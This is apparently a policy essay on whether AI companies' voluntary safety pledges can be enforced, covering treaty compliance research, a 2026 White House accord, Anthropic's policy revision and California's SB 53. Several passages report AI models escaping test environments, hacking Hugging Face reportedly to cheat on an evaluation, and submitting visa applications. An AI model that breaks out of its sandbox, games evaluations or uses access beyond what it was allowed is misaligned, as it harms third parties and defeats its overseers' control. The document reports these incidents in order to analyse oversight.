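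Governments that expect no enforcement may promise only what they would have done anyway, so keeping the promise doesn't show that it changed their behavior. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the treaty. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions when the states signed, or from the trend before then. They admit that both estimates are crude.

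They illustrate the link between depth and punishment with two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff and agree to lower it. Both gain if both comply, but each would gain more for a while by cheating. Let *R* be a country's benefit per period when both comply, *T* its benefit in a period when it alone cheats, and *P* its benefit per period when the deal has collapsed. In the standard form of such models, a threat to suspend the deal for *n* periods deters cheating if

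*T* − *R* ≤ (*R* − *P*) × (*d* + *d*² + … + *dⁿ*)

where *d* is how much a country values a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. The left side is the gain from cheating once, and the right side is the cost of the punishment.

With *d* set at 0.95, Downs and colleagues find that a two-period suspension is enough to support a 5 percent tariff cut. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. Even a permanent collapse of the deal can support a cut of at most about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model, but in general, the more a party promises to do, the more enforcement the promise needs.

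Their historical evidence is suggestive. SALT II, an arms agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, still allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Guzman and Meyer cite SALT II because both sides followed its rules for several years even though the United States never ratified it. That compliance is a less impressive example of voluntary restraint given how much growth the rules allowed.

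In world trade, governments deepened their commitments and strengthened enforcement at the same time. Under the old trade agreement, either party to a dispute could veto the findings of the panel that heard it, and governments had used authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also removed the veto and made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

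Some treaties at the end of the Cold War are possible counterexamples, since they cut missiles and conventional forces sharply with no strong provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues concede that these look like deep agreements, but suspect that a collapsing Soviet Union would have made many of the cuts anyway. The objection is reasonable, but it shows how hard their theory is to refute, because a sceptic can call almost any successful treaty shallow when there is no agreed estimate of what would have happened without it.

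They also dispute that breaches are mostly innocent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s was the most ambitious arms control agreement of its time, and several of its parties cheated. Converted American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was a fifth larger than announced. Vague wording and lack of skill do not explain why ships were secretly too big. Both schools may be right about different promises, with cheating accounting for a larger share of breaches when keeping the promise requires more sacrifice.

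### The trouble with comparing those who sign and those who don't

Downs and colleagues were concerned with which promises governments make, but a similar problem arises from which governments make a given promise. The best-known test comes from the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial difficulty. Members may accept Article VIII of its charter, which binds them not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports, or they may put this off and remain under looser transitional rules.

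Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that countries which had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement were less likely to restrict current-account payments, even after accounting for their economic circumstances. This suggested that the legal commitment changed their behavior. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that governments tend to accept the article once they are already willing and able to comply with it, and that some of the reasons for their willingness are missing from the data. She used a statistical model that allows such unobserved traits to influence both the decision to join and later conduct, and found that the legal commitment had little constraining power of its own.

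Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by matching countries that had looked alike before some of them joined, and still found that joining had an effect. The question is unsettled, partly because matching can only use traits that researchers can observe, and von Stein's approach depends on assumptions about unobserved traits.

If a commitment only screens for companies already inclined to comply, signing it may be good evidence of what a company is like today, but it will not hold the company to that conduct under a new chief executive or after a bad financial year. Wang and colleagues suspected this kind of screening when the earliest signatories of the White House commitments scored highest.

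Selection can also work the other way, because insincere parties risk little by making a promise that nobody enforces. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a statistical study of child deaths and vaccination, notes that some governments ratify human rights treaties they do not intend to keep, in order to join an organisation or deflect criticism. A list of signatories may therefore include both parties that would have behaved well anyway and parties that signed to avoid having to change their behaviour.

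### What 224 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. About 82 of these studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview in Nautilus, *Do International Treaties Work*.

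The team's brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports consistent evidence that treaties on trade and finance had positive results. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian affairs, the sea and security did not show measurable progress overall. The team also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. A summary with the same title by the team's research centre, Global Strategy Lab, reports that only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement here means measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body.

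This is evidence against the view that openness and help will usually suffice, and it is also a reason to doubt that publishing safety reports will by itself restrain AI companies. However, governments choose which treaties get sanctions, and they may include them where they already want the treaty to succeed. The effects of that determination would then be wrongly attributed to the sanctions. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that it planned to examine enforcement before it had results, so it did not find this pattern by testing everything.

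Two further findings complicate the case for punishment. Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they contained formal enforcement. Where treaties had effects, these seemed to come more from persuasion and shifting expectations than from the legal steps of ratification and entry into force, as Chayes and Chayes would have expected.

York University's *Do international treaties actually work* (2022) reports that, of all the treaties in the review, the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful effects, including increases in child labour. Mathieu Poirier, one of the team, suggests that repressive governments may have signed it for the diplomatic rewards while facing few consequences for breaking it. But results for human rights treaties vary with the method, according to the study of child deaths and vaccination, which cites an earlier analysis by Simmons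 that found the convention had a weak beneficial effect on measles vaccination.

The 2022 review also measured whether treaties produced their intended effects rather than whether parties complied, so its findings bear on enforcement only indirectly. A treaty can fail to produce its intended effect even when every party complies fully. Chayes and Chayes recall that parties to the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

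### Where companies differ from states

Trade treaties may work well without formal sanctions because each government can punish a breach by raising its own tariffs. Guzman and Meyer call this reciprocity and note that it fails for human rights, because no state will respond to another state's abuse of its citizens by mistreating its own. AI safety pledges look more like the human rights case. If a laboratory skips a dangerous-capability test, a rival can't punish it by skipping one too, and the people at risk are mostly members of the public, who have no concession to withdraw.

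Treaties also tend to be harder to leave. Many require a state to give notice before withdrawing, and under international law a state may not disregard a treaty merely because its preferences have changed. An AI company can usually replace its framework whenever it chooses. In these respects, a voluntary company pledge is weaker than even a treaty with little enforcement.

In other ways, a company is much easier to bind than a state. International law rests on consent, so a state can generally avoid a duty by not signing the treaty that imposes it. But in the country where a company operates, a legislature can impose a duty on it, a regulator can demand its records, and a court can order it to pay, all without its consent.

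Companies can bind themselves more easily too. Guzman and Meyer note that it would be surprising to see General Motors sign an unenforceable agreement with its main suppliers. Two firms that care about a deal write a contract, because courts will enforce it. Governments often settle for soft law when little stronger is available, but an AI company that makes a non-binding safety promise has usually chosen not to use stronger forms of commitment that it uses every day in its business. It may have good reasons, such as needing to revise a test that turns out to be useless. A public pledge, unlike a supply contract, also has no obvious partner who paid for it and could sue.

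Shareholders can often replace a company's directors, whether for breaking a promise or for keeping an expensive one while a competitor pulls ahead. A company can also merge, be sold or change its legal structure within a few years, so anyone who relies on its pledge needs to know whether the pledge would bind the new owners. Parties to a treaty rarely face this question because states are seldom taken over.

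## Commitments that rest on a company's word

A company that breaks a voluntary promise loses staff, customers, government goodwill or its reputation only if somebody notices the breach and decides to act on it. So it matters who can notice a breach and whether the company can overrule them.

### The White House accord

The most prominent current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and one of Elon Musk's companies. The White House lists Musk's company as SpaceX, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists it as xAI. Microsoft and Amazon joined the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord.

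Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
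3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The wording about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of tests in which their models had reached systems outside the test environment.

All the reports go to the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

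Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, but none of the four layers lets one company inspect another.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The deadlines below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The last column is a judgment about how far their wording would let an outsider check them.

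| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whatever the company announces |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if someone publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Whatever the company publishes |
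| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, who will check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Whatever the company announces |

The dates make the accord more precise, and anyone can now say that a company is late with its roadmap. But they are mostly dates for setting things up. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also have to hire them a month before the internal standards are due, so an auditor could start work with no agreed standard to check against. The commitment to hold a board meeting is weaker still, because the companies only "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee never meets could therefore say that it had tried.

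The accord also has no stated penalty and no enforcer. If one of the six hasn't hired an auditor by New Year's Day, the White House or anyone else can complain, but the accord doesn't require anyone to do more.

### The case for self-regulation

The administration regards this as a strength. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described the accord as a set of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called the move towards a self-regulation standard "in many ways a positive step" but noted that other questions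 remained open.

Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit of early 2025, that legislators who try to prevent poorly understood harms can easily write bad rules. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law meant to protect the environment, whose reviews have delayed clean energy projects for years. He also argues that voluntary practice lets companies find out what works before it becomes compulsory. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and regulators later built on them. The accord's measures could follow the same path, since according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn them into law.

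Existing law also punishes some harms. Under a 1991 law, American regulators fined a political consultant $6 million for robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, similarly argues that security laws would punish companies that neglect the problems the accord addresses. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

Wildeford shares some of that worry. A dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but an AI disaster could be too large to learn from in this way. Aviation also had decades to turn good practice into rules.

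The need for flexibility is a reasonable argument against fixing the content of a safety test, which may well need to change next year. It is a less persuasive reason to omit a completion date for the audits or to let only the company receive the results. A government could set a deadline and require that someone outside the company also receive the results, without deciding how to test a model.

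### Publicity, staff and customers

Publicity works best when a company has published a number that outsiders can hold it to. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that keeps a public dashboard of changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Such a group can embarrass a company but cannot recall a model. It would also have had little to report if xAI had not disclosed the score.

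Employees see much more, and they can object, resign or talk to reporters. Companies that compete for a small number of researchers have reason to care. In 2018, staff protests over a military project led Google to promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that Google later took a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, dismissed employees who protested against it, and formally dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Staff pressure won the promise but did not keep it in place. Management can dismiss protesters, and employees who resign in protest can no longer see what the company does from the inside.

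Some companies make it easier for staff to speak up. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of its policy. In February 2026 it expanded the reporting channels and added a way to make informal inquiries, for employees unsure whether something counts as a violation. It also shares unredacted risk reports with staff who have its regular level of clearance, so more people can notice a problem. All of these reports stay inside the company unless someone takes them outside.

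Customers have the most direct influence on a company's income, but they can't be relied on to enforce this kind of promise. A business that buys access to a model would notice if the model leaked its data, but probably not if the developer skipped a test for biological weapons risks, and it might welcome the earlier release. Public opinion is broader but has a slower effect. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, three-quarters of Americans thought AI firms had not done enough to prevent major damage. Such dissatisfaction affects companies mainly through politicians.

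### Rivals and governments

Companies usually break safety promises because of competition, and the usual remedy is a matching promise from competitors. Game theorists call this problem a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the careful one gains nothing. Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does.

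Now suppose each promises to be careful for as long as the other is. If a company that rushes has a chance *q* of being found out, and its rival responds by rushing too, its average gain from rushing is

4 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 4 − 3*q*

Being careful gains 3, so it is the better choice once *q* is above one third. The threshold depends on the numbers, but whatever the numbers, matching promises work only if companies have a fair idea of what their rivals are doing. Auditors who report only to the audited company's board give rivals little of that information.

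Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments that apply only where Anthropic "can be confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can match them at a similar cost. Anthropic judges the evidence and the cost, so it can in effect decide whether this promise applies.

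Keeping the government's goodwill can be a stronger motive, because a government has many ways to make life hard for a company it distrusts. Within weeks of the signing, the Super Intelligence Force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An Anthropic incident had prompted its first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). This breach reached a government department directly, but officials usually learn of an untested model or an ignored threshold only if the company tells them.

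Officials also choose what to object to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An administration with those priorities may react sharply to an embarrassing incident but ignore a company that drops a promise to slow down. The next administration may have different priorities.

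### Board committees and trusts

Internal bodies have the best view of a company's conduct, and some can block a decision before it causes harm. The accord's fourth layer relies on an independent board committee, whose members could see the audit and demand changes. But a committee usually has only the powers that the full board gives it, and shareholders can usually replace the board. At a company with a controlling shareholder, one person may be able to do that alone. The accord doesn't require the committee to publish its findings, so directors could disagree over a breach without the public learning of it.

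Anthropic has gone further than most companies. Besides its annual outside reviews, it has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance with its policy, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from ordinary shareholders that helps choose the company's directors. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly by arguing that it adds little to existing risk, both the board and the Trust must approve the report that makes the argument. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request outside reviews of these reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This makes the reviews more independent, because the managers whose work is under review no longer have sole control over who reviews it.

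The Trust gets these particular powers from the same policy they help enforce. Anthropic added them by revising the policy and could remove them the same way. An internal body is a stronger safeguard when its powers come from a document that managers cannot rewrite, such as a corporate charter, and when its members can speak publicly if the company overrules them.

### How Anthropic changed its promise

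Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of a company coming to regard its own promise as a mistake. From 2023, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, of 24 February 2026. The comparison below draws mainly on GovAI.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
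|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place | No promise to pause |
| Careless competitors | A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards to match | Anthropic starts with lower safeguards, and raises them if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required for more capable future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
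| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic would make an "affirmative case" for safety once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | That threshold is gone, and a higher one triggers specific security and monitoring goals |
| Reporting | No regular report on overall risk | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in narrow circumstances |

Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had in place but gave up a set of promises about more dangerous models, including one that might soon have applied. On 10 February, two weeks before it dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach that threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

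Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave competition as the reason, telling *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

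Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had hoped that company policies would become a minimum standard for regulation, but that regulation has mostly not arrived. He also writes that the old promise put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model wasn't dangerous, because the opposite finding could have forced a ruinous delay. Karnofsky doesn't believe that the company made unreasonable calls as a result, but any company that grades its own safety tests and has promised to accept a heavy penalty for failing them has a strong reason to grade generously.

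The critics answer that Anthropic had presented the promise as something firmer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasts the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not give in to the Sirens. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said that the policy did tie the company to the mast. The critic argues that the policy could have said so directly if the promise had always depended on competitors, and that a company that can change a commitment at any time has not committed itself. Another critic writes that people relied on the promise when they chose their careers. Someone on the other side replies that there is probably some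 truth in this, but asks for specific examples of who promised what to whom.

The old text partly supports each side. It contained an escape clause, which first applied in an "extreme emergency" and later when any rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the clause was in a footnote, and GovAI's reviewers think Anthropic failed to correct the common impression that the promise was binding. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. On balance they prefer an honest revision to a promise Anthropic would not keep, though they worry other companies will use the revision as an excuse. They also point out that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation that binds everyone.

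The pause promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it led the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company kept those filters. But when Anthropic's leaders decided that the commercial cost of the promise was too high, nobody outside the company could hold them to it, and the main consequence of dropping it was a loss of trust.

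### What OpenAI's pauses show

Companies sometimes accept real setbacks for safety without a court order. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes the episode. On 18 August, the company had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). A company that stops frontier training for eleven days loses ground to rivals that keep working. When OpenAI resumed, it had cut off its frontier training runs from live internet access.

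The September pause went beyond the clearest promise in OpenAI's safety framework, which covers deploying models, not training them. The pause therefore reflects well on the company's willingness to act, but shows less about what enforces its promises. The danger was already visible and could have hurt OpenAI itself, and the company could finish the repair in days. A harder test would be a model that fails a safety evaluation for reasons nobody knows how to fix, just as a competitor is about to release a better model. Anthropic's old promise covered roughly that situation, but Anthropic withdrew it before the situation arose.

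The pause also can't show that the accord works, because it began nine days before the signing. Press attention, worried staff, fear of regulation or good sense could explain the pause.

### Revision, weakening and breach

Promises can fail in several ways, some much easier for outsiders to notice than others. In an open revision, the company announces the change and explains why, as Anthropic did in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the new policy, still credits the company for revising it openly, because he considers it more honest to break a commitment officially than to break it silently later. He thinks quietly changing the text just before a release would have been worse.

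Silent weakening means changing a commitment's text or scope without drawing attention to the change. Some changes are only partly silent. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic recorded the change in its public log but described it there as a minor revision. A reader who relied on the headline commitment would not have known that it now covered less.

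A company breaches a promise when it acts against it without changing it. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 looks like a breach if the 50 percent limit applied to every model. Companies often dispute that a breach occurred. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, which seemed to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour under its framework. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the text was not ambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before the model went on sale.

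Sometimes the dispute is about facts instead. Google has promised new evaluations whenever an update brings a material increase in performance. In February 2026 its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. Outsiders couldn't check at the time which model Deep Think ran on. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

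A company that breaches its own commitment can also revise it. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The delay was harmless and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, which is more than most companies do. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing evaluations made them worse. That may well be right, but Anthropic set the new interval itself after missing the deadline.

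## Commitments that law turns into duties

A law can let someone outside a company punish it for breaking a safety promise, even one the company wrote itself and made voluntarily. California was the first US state to do this for frontier AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. The European Union has larger fines and a regulator that can order a model off the market.

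### One pledge under SB 53

Whether SB 53 applies to the pledge "We will not release a model that fails test T" depends first on the company's size. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must have a framework, and only they can be fined. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

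A threshold based on computing power can miss a very capable model trained efficiently. The Legislature anticipated this and told California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the department can't change the definitions itself.

For a large developer with T in its framework, the law works like this:

1. The company publishes the framework, which must describe its approach to ten subjects. These include how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework at least once a year.
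2. When it releases a new model, or before, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part.
3. It has to follow the framework. If it releases a model that failed T, it breaks the law as well as its promise.
4. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it followed the framework, unless it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds.
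5. If the company fails at any of this, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Nobody else can bring that suit.

The largest fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company in this group, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, and one bad release might amount to several. It also gives the state no power to block the release.

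The lawsuit may deter a company more than the fine, since the company would have to defend its conduct in public and probably hand over internal documents. A judge would also decide what the framework means, which is an improvement on a voluntary promise that the company interprets for itself, although the ruling would come long after the release. The good-faith exception covers false statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misread its own rule could still owe a penalty.

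### How the attorney general would find out

The attorney general can't sue over a failed test that nobody outside the company knows about. SB 53 requires no audit, so enforcement depends heavily on employees reporting such failures.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting a violation of SB 53, or punish them for reporting one. The same protection applies to reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction,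 committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

The employee needs reasonable cause for the belief, not proof. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but the list does not include journalists or watchdog groups. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

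Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, but not with any director or officer accused in the report.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed the group of employees who qualify for its special whistleblower protections. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers that a colleague faked the results of T may not qualify. That engineer would still have some protection, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees.

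California keeps most of what it learns confidential. The Legislature exempted incident reports, employees' reports and companies' summaries of internal risks from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowing, but with the companies' identities removed, so an outsider grading one company's pledge will learn little from them.

### The company writes the rule

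The central weakness of SB 53 is that a company has to obey a document it wrote itself. The company must describe how it sets thresholds and reduces risks, but the law does not require any particular threshold or a promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company could therefore lawfully publish a framework with no pledge like the one about T.

The company can also delete the pledge later. After a material change, a company has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification. No official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. On a literal reading, the company could drop T on Monday, release the failing model on Tuesday and publish the new framework and its justification four weeks later. The attorney general could reply that the published version still applied on Tuesday, and a court might agree. The attorney general could not make that argument if the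 company published the change before the release.

The 30-day rule therefore makes it much harder for developers to weaken a framework silently, but they can still lawfully weaken it in the open. Many of the retreats that Zhu traced between framework versions would still be legal if the developer published a reason.

Liability may encourage companies to promise less, or to put their firmer promises in separate voluntary policies like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Legislature defined "framework" broadly, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the attorney general could argue that a voluntary policy counts. Until a court decides, a promise is safer to rely on if it appears in the document a company published to comply with the law than if it appears only in a voluntary policy.

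Earlier drafts of the bill left companies less freedom. The July 2025 version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers also removed a provision letting the attorney general write rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The main defence of SB 53 is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma that regulating early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices, and makes them disclose evidence that lawmakers can use when they write later rules. The approach and its name come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote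 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

This is a good argument for a first law if the right evidence reaches the state and lawmakers act on it. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could plausibly update SB 53. Congress is much slower, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that a federal version could go out of date unless an agency had authority to adjust it. The first test of whether the right evidence reaches the state came within seven months.

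### The hack that California's law missed

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

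OpenAI revealed the hack itself. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that SB 53 did not require it to. Under the law, a company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of the statute, not an official finding.

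| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Nothing near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported injury |
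| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The closest match, but it requires both deception and evidence of a higher risk of mass harm |

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. The definitions mostly require that people have already been hurt, so they excluded the kind of warning that a law meant to gather evidence should collect.

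On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and would need stronger security throughout development. The request may be sincere and also serve OpenAI's interests. OpenAI says its own new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that competitors may find such costs harder to absorb.

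### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known alleged breach of SB 53 came in the law's second month, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Before 2026, the dispute over which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for that model would have affected only the company's reputation, but under SB 53 failing to follow the framework is also a legal violation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the case especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it, and may change it as needed.

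The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but that statement doesn't oblige it to act in this case. The allegation remains unproven. The Midas Project can't take OpenAI to court over it under SB 53, and the attorney general has no duty to sue. A violation that looks clear to outsiders may therefore go unpunished because an official has other priorities or privately thinks the company is right, and outsiders wouldn't see either reason.

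### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher. The governor reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its text with the text of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

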